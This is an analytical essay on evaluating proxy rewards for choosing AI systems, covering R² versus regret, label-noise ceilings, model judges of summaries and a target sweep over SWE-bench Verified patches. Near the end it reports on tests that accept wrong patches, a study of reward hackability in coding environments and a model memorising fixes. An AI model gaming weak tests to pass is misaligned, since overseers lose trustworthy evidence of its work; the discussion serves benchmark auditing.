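$$q_{\text{sharp}}(x,a) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\tau}\sigma\left(\frac{\ell_\tau(x,a) - 0.9}{0.02}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

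Two summaries with no unsupported claims, whose rubric averages are 0.92 and 0.88 for every user type and set of weights, show the effect of the curve alone. The curve's inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, and the target rewards are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the curve widens a gap of 4 points to 46. For two summaries with averages of 0.70 and 0.60, both target rewards are practically zero, so the curve nearly eliminates a gap of 10 points.

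The 16th power matters just as much. Suppose one user type weights faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses the same weights in reverse. Raising them to the 16th power gives 99% of the weight to the score each type weights most. Take a summary that scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. Under the smooth target the two types rate it 0.86 and 0.74, so they roughly agree. Under the sharpened target they rate it 0.99 and 0.00.

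The penalty for unsupported claims is surprisingly weak. Each one lowers $\ell_\tau$ by only 0.005, which matters only for summaries near the threshold.

### R² and regret under the two targets

Jin and Syrgkanis fitted two linear models to each target and tested them on held-out data. One uses the judge's four rubric scores. The other uses the auxiliary features, which they derive from the stored runs and from metadata about the judged outputs. (Anyone copying this design should check that such features are available before paying for the judging.)

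| What the linear fit uses | R², smooth target | R², sharpened target |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| Auxiliary features | 0.161 | 0.171 |

They also report recommendation regret under both targets for four of the six fitting methods, averaged over the log and label budgets.

| Method | Regret, smooth | Regret, sharpened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI (pools log and labels) | 0.0126 | 0.0423 | 3.4 |
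| OBS-Only (log only) | 0.0125 | 0.0477 | 3.8 |
| EXP-Only (labels only) | 0.0147 | 0.0376 | 2.6 |
| Representation-EXP (labels and auxiliary features) | 0.0267 | 0.0773 | 2.9 |

An obvious explanation for the lower rubric fit and higher regrets is that sharpening moved the target away from anything the proxies could predict. Jin and Syrgkanis lean towards this explanation, but they call it an empirical diagnostic, not a formal result.

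The R² of 1.000 is true by construction. Swapping the two sums in the smooth target gives

$$q_{\text{smooth}}(x,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \bar w_k\, s_k(x,a), \qquad \bar w_k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_\tau w_{\tau k}$$

The target reward is a linear function of the judge's four scores, so a linear regression on those scores will recover it exactly from a modest number of summaries. The held-out fit would be 1.000 even if the judge had assigned the scores at random. It therefore helps check that the code works, but it is not evidence that the rubric captures what readers want.

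After the fall to 0.779, the missing 0.221 mostly measures how far the sharpened target is from a straight-line formula. The target still depends only on the rubric scores and the count of unsupported claims, so a flexible enough model given those five numbers could in principle predict it perfectly. An evaluator who sees a drop like this should try a curved or threshold-shaped model before collecting new measurements.

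The R² for the auxiliary features is more informative, since nothing forces it to be high or low. A value of 0.161 means that the typical prediction error is $\sqrt{1-0.161} = 0.92$ times as large as the error from always guessing the average, an improvement of 8%. But sharpening raised this R² slightly, to 0.171, while the regret of Representation-EXP, the method that relies on these features, nearly tripled from 0.0267 to 0.0773, so R² alone would not have revealed the change.

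### Why the regrets are hard to compare

The increase in regret does not necessarily mean that the auxiliary features became worse and that R² failed to detect it. R² divides by the target's variance, so it has no units, but regret is in the target's units. If an evaluator doubled every target score, each regret would double and each R² would stay the same. Sharpening also changes the scale, but unevenly. It stretches gaps between scores near the threshold and shrinks the others, so the same wrong choice can produce more than ten times as much regret as before.

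The ratios in the regret table support this explanation. Regret rose by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 for every method, including the two that don't use the auxiliary features and rely wholly or partly on the log. Representation-EXP had 2.1 times the regret of CVCI under the smooth target and 1.8 times under the sharpened one, so it did slightly better relative to CVCI after the change. The nearly constant R² may have accurately reflected the features' predictive power, but it doesn't measure how much regret a mistake causes.

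A fairer comparison would divide each regret by the regret of picking a system at random under the same target. A result of 0.3 would then mean, for any target, that the proxy's choices have 70% less regret than random picking.

The two methods that rely on the log were best under the smooth target, but EXP-Only was best under the sharpened one. One plausible reason is that confounding does more harm when user types disagree. Under the smooth target, all users would give a summary similar ratings, so it hardly matters which of them rate it. But if one type rates it 0.99 and another 0.00, the log's average depends almost entirely on which users chose the system.

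### What a single R² leaves out

An R² over all summaries combines variation in how hard the articles are to summarise with variation in quality between summaries of the same article. Only the second kind helps with choosing a system for a given article. Suppose that each accounts for half of the target's variance. A proxy that perfectly predicts each article's difficulty, but gives all 20 summaries of an article the same score, would have an R² of 0.50 and be no help in choosing between them.

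The remedy is to subtract each article's average from both the target and the predictions before computing R². *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) makes a similar distinction for correlations. Its summary-level correlation compares summaries of the same article, then averages over the articles. Its system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all articles, then compares the systems.

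A method can also have a low R² on individual summaries but estimate averages accurately. Jin and Syrgkanis measured how closely each method estimated a system's average target reward over the test articles, using 20,000 log rows and between 100 and 800 randomised labels. Representation-EXP had the smallest typical error, 0.0201, compared with 0.0479 for both CVCI and OBS-Only and 0.0835 for EXP-Only. It also had the highest regret. Errors on individual summaries can cancel out in an average, but they don't cancel when the evaluator chooses the best summary for each article.

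They also tried to improve these averages with a "doubly robust" correction, which adds the proxy's average error on a system's randomised labels to that system's estimate. With 100 labels, this lowered the error of OBS-Only to 0.0393 but raised it for the other three, nearly doubling it for EXP-Only, to 0.1607. Those 100 labels were spread over 20 systems, so each correction averages over about five labels. With 800 labels, the correction also reduced CVCI's error, from 0.0479 to 0.0325.

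### What more randomised labels change

A poor fit can come from features that lack the necessary information or from having too few labels. Collecting more labels is the simplest way to tell which. Jin and Syrgkanis report these regrets under the smooth target:

| Log rows | Randomised labels | EXP-Only | OBS-Only | CVCI | Grounded | Representation-EXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0200 | 0.0330 |
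| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0133 | 0.0184 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 | 0.0133 | 0.0365 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 | 0.0135 | 0.0124 |

(The four values for Representation-EXP average 0.0251, a little below the 0.0267 in the earlier table. The pattern is the same.)

Going from 20 to 200 labels cut the regret of Representation-EXP by almost half with the small log and by two thirds with the large one. Much of its regret at 20 labels therefore came from having too few labels, even though the features explain only about a sixth of the target's variance. CVCI's regret did not change with more labels, and it is close or equal to that of OBS-Only, which suggests that CVCI's tuning gave nearly all the weight to the log. Using ten times as many log rows lowered CVCI's regret by only 0.0008.

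EXP-Only gives a rough idea of how noisy these numbers are. It doesn't use the logged ratings, so its regret should not depend on the size of the log. Yet with 20 labels, its regret is 0.0170 in the small-log experiment and 0.0140 in the large-log one, presumably by chance. The differences of 0.0002 between the best methods at 200 labels are far smaller than this gap of 0.0030, too small to justify choosing one method over another.

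In their controlled simulation with known true rewards, Jin and Syrgkanis again found that the best method depends on the number of labels. With 20,000 log rows and 20 labels, CVCI had the lowest regret at all six strengths of user influence. With 100 labels, EXP-Only had the lowest regret at five of the six.

### How label noise caps R²

An R² of 1.000 is possible in this benchmark because the target is a stored score that never changes. Human ratings do change. If two experts give the same summary 0.6 and 0.8, no proxy can predict both. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived the highest R² that a perfect model could expect to reach on noisy labels:

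$$R^2_{\max} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the label noise}}{\text{variance of the observed labels}}$$

The main example is predicting the temperature at which an enzyme works best. Repeated measurements of the same enzyme had a noise of 7.84 °C, and the standard deviation across all the labels was 16.32 °C. The ceiling is therefore $1 - 7.84^2/16.32^2 = 0.77$. The best model at first reached 0.42, or 55% of the ceiling.

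Suppose that observed ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise in one person's rating has a standard deviation of 0.15. The ceiling on R² is $1 - 0.0225/0.0625 = 0.64$. If three people rate each output and the evaluator averages their scores, the noise variance falls to a third and the ceiling rises to 0.84. The same proxy will then have a higher R², so evaluators should divide each R² by its ceiling before comparing studies with different numbers of raters.

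The evaluator can estimate the ceiling by having two people independently rate the same outputs. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals the ceiling for predicting one person's rating. Biases that the raters share don't count as noise. If both overrate long summaries, the estimated ceiling will be high even though their ratings differ from the target reward in the same way.

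The ceiling also helps you decide what to fix. When Li and colleagues added one relevant feature, the temperature at which the enzyme's organism grows best, their R² rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Removing doubtful labels raised it only a little more, to 0.61. In their simulations, cleaner labels did not help when the model had only a few of the relevant features. An R² of 0.16 is so far below any likely ceiling that improving the features seems more worthwhile than using more careful raters.

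### Putting an interval on R²

Any R² from a few dozen prompts is uncertain, and how uncertain depends on what counts as one observation. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives formulas for how much data a prediction study needs, but they assume one outcome per unit and no clustering. A grid of articles and systems violates both assumptions because each article has 20 summaries that share its difficulty. The paper also shows that held-out R² is not simply the square of the held-out correlation, as it would be on the data used for fitting, so evaluators should calculate the uncertainty interval for whichever of the two they report.

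For a rough estimate, let $N$ be the number of summaries, $m$ the number per article and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors on two summaries of the same article. The effective sample size and the approximate standard error of R² are

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{2\sqrt{R^2}\,(1-R^2)}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3. The 960 summaries then carry about as much information as 143 independent ones, and an R² of 0.161 has a standard error of 0.056, which gives a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.27. A single test set of ten articles has 200 summaries, equivalent to only about 30 independent ones, and the interval for the same R² runs from −0.08 to 0.40. Because that interval includes zero, one such split cannot show that the features are better than guessing.

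Averaging over 30 random splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but all 30 reuse the same 48 articles. The spread between repetitions therefore understates the uncertainty about the fit on new articles.

With the bootstrap, the evaluator doesn't need to guess $\rho$. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) lists bootstrap intervals as an alternative to intervals based on a standard error. On a grid, the evaluator could proceed as follows.

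1. Divide the articles into five groups. Predict each group with a proxy fitted on the other four, so that every article has held-out predictions.
2. Draw 48 articles at random with replacement, and 20 systems in the same way, and keep the summaries where they meet.
3. Compute R² on this resampled grid.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling the systems as well as the articles makes confidence intervals much more reliable for new systems and articles. Deutsch and colleagues tested this on SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries (100 news articles, 16 systems) with human ratings. They used half of the systems and articles to compute 95% intervals for a metric's correlation with human ratings, then checked whether each interval contained the correlation on the other half. When they resampled only the articles, 70% of the intervals did for system-level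 correlations and 73% for summary-level ones. When they resampled both, the figures were 98% and 93%. The same resampling can be applied to R². An evaluator who only cares about the 20 systems in the grid can resample only the articles.

To compare two R² values, such as 0.161 and 0.171, the evaluator should compute both on the same resamples and then compute a confidence interval for their difference. Both values are based on the same summaries, so much of the noise cancels.

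### Do model judges of summaries agree with people?

In this benchmark, the target reward is a score given by a judge model. If the judge's scores don't track readers' opinions, a high R² would only show that the proxy predicts the judge's scores.

Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result on SummEval among the studies here, in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge and compared its scores with the dataset's human ratings. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 over the four dimensions (0.71 for coherence, 0.68 for consistency, 0.63 for fluency and 0.59 for relevance). They call this high agreement, and it is good for a judge of single summaries. But squaring 0.65 gives 0.42, so more than half of the variation in people's rankings remains unexplained, although some of that is noise among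 the raters. SummEval has also been public for years, so newer judges may have seen its ratings in training. Its older summaries probably differ more obviously in quality than those of current models.

Small judges do much worse. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that correlation with SummEval's expert ratings was 0.38 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about zero for a 1-billion-parameter one.

Agreement seems to depend even more on which people the judge is compared with. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, ran 17 open-weight judges with up to 14 billion parameters on SummEval. The rank correlation between the judges' and the people's estimates of summary quality was 0.37. Dropping the smaller judges raised it to 0.41, and also dropping the five crowd workers, which left three experts, raised it to 0.69. An evaluator who reports that a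 judge agrees with humans should therefore specify who those humans were.

To find which cases are hard to judge, Cong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for each summary's quality, each rater's strictness and the difficulty of each dimension. They called a case hard if the actual ratings deviated from the model's predictions by more than the group's median. Difficulty for people and difficulty for judges were only weakly correlated, at 0.15. Consistency, meaning whether the facts match the article, was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%. Consistency is close to what Jin and Syrgkanis call faithfulness, so their faithfulness score may be less reliable than their other three rubric scores. However, a large deviation can also come from a poorly fitting statistical model, and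 the stronger judge that Feng and colleagues used did comparatively well on consistency.

Evidence from other datasets is mixed. Gehrmann found that a metric trained for the task outperformed general-purpose judges, but mentions that another group found the opposite in a similar setup and considers the question open.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and five leading models compare human-written summaries with the models' own, excluding each model's judgements of its own summaries. Depending on the model and dataset, the crowd workers ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of cases, and the model judges did so in 70% to 95%. This is good agreement on a large difference between human and model summaries. It is much weaker evidence of agreement on close calls between 20 similar systems, which Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmark requires.

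Comparing a judge with human agreement can make the judge look better than it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 between pairs of annotators and 0.71 between its judge and the average of the three annotators, and concludes that the judge is comparable to the lower end of human agreement. But the average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If the annotators' errors are unrelated, a fourth annotator would have a correlation of about 0.83 with the average of the other three. The judge's 0.71 is clearly below this fairer benchmark.

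Errors also build up because the proxy approximates the judge's scores, which themselves approximate people's scores. An R² of 0.161 corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.40 between the proxy's auxiliary-feature predictions and the judge-based target. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.65 with people's. If the features carry no information about people's scores beyond what the judge's scores capture, and we take the lower bound of 0.40, the proxy's correlation with people's scores is $0.40 \times 0.65 = 0.26$, an R² of about 0.07. Without the assumption about the features, that correlation could be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.96. Finding the actual value requires collecting some human ratings for the same summaries and computing the proxy's R² against them.

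Even a modest correlation can save money once an evaluator has some human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores to estimate the difference in quality between two translation systems. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.65 would save about 42% of the ratings, and one of 0.26 about 7%. The correlation must be between score differences for two systems on the same inputs, so an evaluator can't simply take it from a published SummEval result.

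## Varying the definition of the target: a coding benchmark

A held-out R² measures how well a proxy fits one definition of the target reward, but sensible people define the target differently. One developer may only care whether a patch fixes the bug, while another also wants a small change that is easy to review. In a target sweep, the evaluator changes the definition in steps and recomputes the fit and the regret at each step to see which conclusions depend on it. Jin and Syrgkanis's coding benchmark compares 25 definitions, while the summarisation benchmark compared two.

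### How a target sweep works

1. Break the target into components, and score every output on each component separately.
2. Write a formula that combines the components using one or two adjustable weights. The extreme settings should be definitions that somebody would defend.
3. Keep the outputs, the train-test splits and the random seeds the same throughout, so that only the target changes.
4. At each setting, recompute the target, refit the proxy, and record the held-out R² and the regret. Also record how well each main component predicts the target on its own.
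5. Note where the best method or model changes, and compare that point with the weights that the people using the results would accept.

The sweep needs no new labels, because a new weight only changes how the component scores are combined. This is a good reason to ask graders for separate component scores. If they gave each patch a single overall mark, they would have to regrade every patch for each new definition of the target.

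If the conclusion is the same for every weight that people would accept, they don't need to agree on the exact weight. If it changes within that range, the users of the evaluation have to agree on a definition of the target first, and they can't settle that by improving the proxy.

### The patches and the formula

The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, and the patches come from BouncerBench, a public pool of AI-written patches that Mathews and Nagappan released in 2025. Jin and Syrgkanis store one patch for each pair of issue and coding agent and score it on four components. Fix success, $c_1$, is whether the patch passes the issue's tests. The other three, $c_2$ to $c_4$, summarise the patch's size, its locality (how concentrated the changes are) and its focus on the issue.

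Each simulated user type $u$ has its own weights on the four components. The reward it gives a patch is

$$Y_u = w_{u1}\,\alpha_{\text{fix}}\,c_1 + (1-w_{u1})\,g_u$$

$$g_u = \bar c_u - \omega_{\text{weak}}\left(\bar c_u - c_{\min}\right)$$

Here $g_u$ is a quality score, $\bar c_u$ is the average of the patch's size, locality and focus scores, using the user's own weights, and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest of those three scores. The target reward is the average of $Y_u$ over the user types.

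The sweep varies two weights. The fix-success weight $\alpha_{\text{fix}}$ sets how much a working fix counts, and the weakest-link weight $\omega_{\text{weak}}$ sets how much a patch's worst quality component determines its quality score. Each weight takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, giving a 5 by 5 grid. Every cell uses 2,000 log rows and 100 randomised labels, and the user type has a medium influence on the choice of agent.

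Take a user whose weight on fix success, $w_{u1}$, is 0.5, and two patches for the same issue. One works but is clumsy, with a quality score of 0.4. The other is tidy, with a quality score of 0.8, but doesn't fix the bug. Their rewards are $0.5\,\alpha_{\text{fix}} + 0.2$ and $0.4$, so the working patch overtakes the failing one once the fix-success weight passes 0.4. In general, the working patch overtakes at

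$$\alpha^* = \frac{1-w_{u1}}{w_{u1}}\,(g_{\text{failing}} - g_{\text{working}})$$

For a user with a weight of 0.75, this happens at 0.13. For a user with a weight of 0.25, the formula gives 1.2, so the tidy patch that doesn't work ranks higher throughout the sweep. Few developers would defend that ranking, and it is easy to miss from the formula alone.

The weakest-link weight $\omega_{\text{weak}}$ can also reverse the ranking of two patches. Suppose one patch scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three quality components, another scores 0.6 on all of them, and the user weights the components equally. With simple averaging, the uneven patch scores 0.7 and the even one 0.6. As $\omega_{\text{weak}}$ goes from 0 to 1, the uneven patch's quality score falls linearly to 0.3 while the other stays the same, so the uneven patch ranks lower once the weight passes 0.25.

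### What changed along the sweep

Representation-EXP fits the randomised labels using only the auxiliary features, which here are statistics about the patch. Jin and Syrgkanis compare its regret with the lower of the regrets of OBS-Only and CVCI, both of which can use the logged ratings. A negative gap means that Representation-EXP had lower regret.

| Weakest-link weight | Gap at fix-success weight 0 | Gap at 0.25 | Gap at 1 |
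|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0039 | +0.0003 | +0.0415 |
| 0.25 | −0.0034 | +0.0024 | +0.0375 |

The fit moved the same way. With a weakest-link weight of 0, the R² of the auxiliary features fell from 0.347 at fix-success weight 0 to 0.081 at weight 1. Over the same range, the R² of a fit on fix success alone rose from about 0 to 0.967. Jin and Syrgkanis's explanation is that patch statistics predict how tidy a patch is much better than whether it works, so a proxy learned from them helps only while the target mostly measures tidiness. That seems right to me, since a three-line patch can easily be wrong.

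The rise to 0.967 is mostly arithmetic, because fix success is one of the ingredients of the target. The R² of about 0 at the start shows that fix success and quality are nearly uncorrelated among these patches, so their variances simply add up. If $k$ is the ratio of the two variances at a fix-success weight of 1, the share of the target's variance that comes from fix success is

$$s(\alpha_{\text{fix}}) = \frac{k\,\alpha_{\text{fix}}^2}{1 + k\,\alpha_{\text{fix}}^2}, \qquad k = \frac{0.967}{0.033} \approx 29$$

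This gives shares for fix success of 0%, 65%, 88%, 94% and 97% at the five steps, so fix success already accounts for most of the target at the second step.

The R² of 0.081 is more informative. At that value, predictions from the patch statistics have a typical error only 4% smaller than always guessing the average. Part of that fit comes from the quality component, and without it the statistics explain roughly 7% of the variance in fix success. The main text refers readers to the appendix, but the appendix does not describe how Jin and Syrgkanis computed these R² values, so it is unclear whether they kept all patches for an issue on the same side of the split.

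The results also depend on how the quality components combine. At a fix-success weight of 0, Representation-EXP has the lowest regret only for weakest-link weights of 0 and 0.25. At weakest-link weights of 0.5 and above, CVCI-Residual or OBS-Only has the lowest regret, by a margin of 0.0002 or less. The Grounded method, which corrects a baseline predictor, has 0.0495 more regret than OBS-Only under simple averaging but only 0.0126 more under the pure weakest-link rule.

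### How firm is the crossover at 0.25?

Jin and Syrgkanis estimate that Representation-EXP loses its lead at a fix-success weight of about 0.25. They show convincingly that the lead reverses, but not that it does so near that weight.

At a fix-success weight of 0.25 and a weakest-link weight of 0, Representation-EXP is 0.0003 behind in the main text but wins in the appendix table. The caption of the main figure gives 30 random seeds and the appendix gives 10, which could explain the disagreement, though the paper doesn't mention it. Jin and Syrgkanis call a result a near-tie when the gap is below 0.003, and this gap is a tenth of that.

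By that rule, only four of the 25 cells have a clear winner. Representation-EXP wins two, both at a fix-success weight of 0, and OBS-Only wins the other two, both at a weight of 1. This count understates the main contrast, because OBS-Only and CVCI often finish close together at the top, with Representation-EXP far behind.

The grid is also too coarse to locate a crossover. With simple averaging, a straight line between the first two gaps crosses zero at a weight of 0.23, but nothing was measured between 0 and 0.25, and a little noise in the second gap could move the crossing above 0.25. Jin and Syrgkanis suggest checking whether the auxiliary features predict the target better than fix success does on its own. Given the variance shares above, the R² curves for these two predictors should cross at a weight of about 0.11. The sweep has no step near 0.11, so it can't show whether R² and regret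 cross over at the same weight.

The size of the gaps is misleading for a different reason. Raising the fix-success weight adds to the reward without taking anything away from quality. For a user with $w_{u1} = 0.5$, the highest possible reward grows from 0.5 to 1 along the sweep. The target's standard deviation grows even more, by a factor of about 5.5 if the variances add up as described. In raw units, Representation-EXP's loss at the end of the sweep is nearly 11 times its gain at the start. In standard deviations of the target, it is about twice the gain. (This is a rough correction, since regret depends on how much patches for the same issue differ, and the standard deviation covers all patches.)

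### Choosing the steps, the scale and the near-tie threshold

Equal steps in a weight are not equal steps in the target. A better approach is to choose the share $s$ of variance that a component should contribute and solve for the weight:

$$\alpha_{\text{fix}} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{(1-s)\,k}}$$

In this benchmark, shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to weights of about 0.11, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.55. After a first pass, the evaluator can add steps around any point where the best method changes, which takes only computing time.

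To keep the target on one scale, the evaluator can use weights that sum to 1, such as $\alpha\,c_1 + (1-\alpha)\,g$. The reward then always lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$ means that only fix success counts. The spread of the rewards can still change, so the regrets need normalising as well. Dividing by the regret of a random choice, as suggested for the summarisation benchmark, gives

$$\text{Normalised regret} = \frac{\sum_x \left[\max_a q(x,a) - q(x,\hat a(x))\right]}{\sum_x \left[\max_a q(x,a) - \bar q(x)\right]}$$

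where $\bar q(x)$ is the average target reward of all the patches for issue $x$. Take the clumsy working patch and the tidy failing one again, and a proxy that always picks the worse of the two. Its regret is 0.2 at a fix-success weight of 0 and 0.3 at a weight of 1, but its normalised regret is 2 in both cases. The sums matter because a single issue can have a denominator of zero. At a weight of 0.4, the two patches tie and no choice has any regret.

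The evaluator should set the near-tie threshold before seeing the results, and the threshold should reflect both practical importance and noise. For importance, the evaluator could decide that differences below 2% of the random-choice regret don't matter. For noise, they can compute the gap between two methods on the same splits and check whether its 95% interval excludes zero.

If this gap varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.006, its standard error is 0.0019 with 10 seeds and 0.0011 with 30. Establishing a gap of 0.0003 would take about 1,600 seeds, and even that would only show which method is better on the issues in the cache.

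### Working patches that fail the tests

The sweep treats $c_1$ as true fix success, but $c_1$ is a test result. SWE-bench Verified uses tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes such tests as a proxy for what the developer intended.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 largely to remove tests that reject working patches. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation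 details. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another task, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

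The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit skipped 362 tasks. METR found fewer errors of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible, because with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%, and because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

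The research group Epoch AI calls the benchmark's error rate relatively low in an analysis of what the benchmark measures, but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its current page about it, *SWE-bench Verified*.

Other collections have similar problems. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro but later found that it also had many broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that an automated audit flagged 387 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks (53%) for engineers to revise, though a flag indicates only a suspected fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard to SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Two AI models had to produce and run an alternative fix, and a task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the models judged valid. This happened for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed 963 of them.

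Evaluators should start by checking the tasks that no model solves. In *The Verification Horizon*, these tasks were much more likely to be faulty than tasks that models often solved. The Qwen team also built a model judge to assess whether a task's tests match its instructions. Compared with human labels, the judge's best version had a precision of 76% (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 87% (the share of the human positive labels that it found). It can therefore reduce the number of tasks that humans need to review, but it can't replace human review.

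### Broken patches that pass the tests

The 2024 review of SWE-bench Verified looked for tests that reject valid patches, but not for tests that accept wrong ones. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in robot software, points this out and cites later findings by other researchers. One group identified 345 wrong patches that had passed. Another reported that the tests for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept at least one incorrect patch. A third reported that 29.6% of the patches counted as successful behave differently from the original developers' fix.

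These percentages measure different things. The 77% is a share of tasks, and a task's tests can accept one contrived wrong patch but still classify nearly every real submission correctly. For an evaluator who uses test results as labels, the useful number is the share of passing patches that are wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, estimated that share for the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. They generated extra tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach, then wrote plausible but incorrect patches and added tests that caught them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. It lost 21% of its passes, only slightly more than the average, so a small difference in how often the tests are wrong can change the order of agents with similar scores.

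Stronger tests can also reject correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 where the new tests depended on details of the original developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which short Python programs passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a much larger set, and could confirm that the code was wrong in only 48% of them. This is a reason for caution about counts of wrong code based on stronger tests, though Zhang studied small models on simple problems, so the figure may not carry over to SWE-bench Verified.

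Zhang also stresses that these errors persist. A wrong program that passes weak tests passes them every time, so rerunning the tests or averaging over seeds does not remove the error.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) shows that an unusually high pass rate can be a misleading sign that a task has weak tests. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 63.5% on tasks whose tests the audit had flagged for accepting wrong patches, and 25.7% on the rest. Most of that difference arose because the flagged tasks were easier. An attacker can usually get a wrong patch accepted only on a task it could have passed anyway, and flagging every task the attacker could pass gave nearly the same gap. The weak tests themselves did raise pass rates, but only modestly.

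Memorisation can make test results misleading even when the tests are sound. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Its patch passed, but this is weak evidence of how well it would fix a new bug.

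### Maintainers' decisions as the target

Even a patch that fixes the bug may not be good enough to merge. The maintainers in the METR study would have merged only about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written ones. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The first two reasons mean the tests missed a functional error. Rejecting a patch for poor code reflects a disagreement about the target, and corresponds to raising the weight on quality in the sweep.

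The reasons patches were unacceptable differed between models. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 4 Opus produced acceptable patches at about the same rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its unacceptable patches passed the tests and had only quality problems. A comparison of these models therefore depends partly on how much code quality counts.

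METR also ran, in effect, a small target sweep by replacing the decision to merge with a more lenient standard, that the patch is more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written patches met a standard of this kind, compared with the 68% that the maintainers would have merged. The raw gap between the test score and the maintainers' score shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. The results under the two standards were very similar once adjusted for the share of human-written patches that met each one, so maintainers' fussiness about finishing touches doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

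Several factors limit how far these results generalise. The four maintainers covered three of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, they couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, builds the decision to merge into the benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, with 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote and spent over 40 hours each on. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser quality points. If $B$ is 1 when a patch clears every blocker and 0 otherwise, the score is

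$$Y = B\sum_k v_k\,s_k$$

where $s_k$ records whether the patch meets criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is that criterion's weight. Under this rule, a tidy patch that doesn't fix the bug scores zero. In the additive formula of Jin and Syrgkanis, such a patch can beat a working one. An evaluator who doubts that tidiness should ever compensate for a missing fix can add a rule like this to the sweep as another definition.

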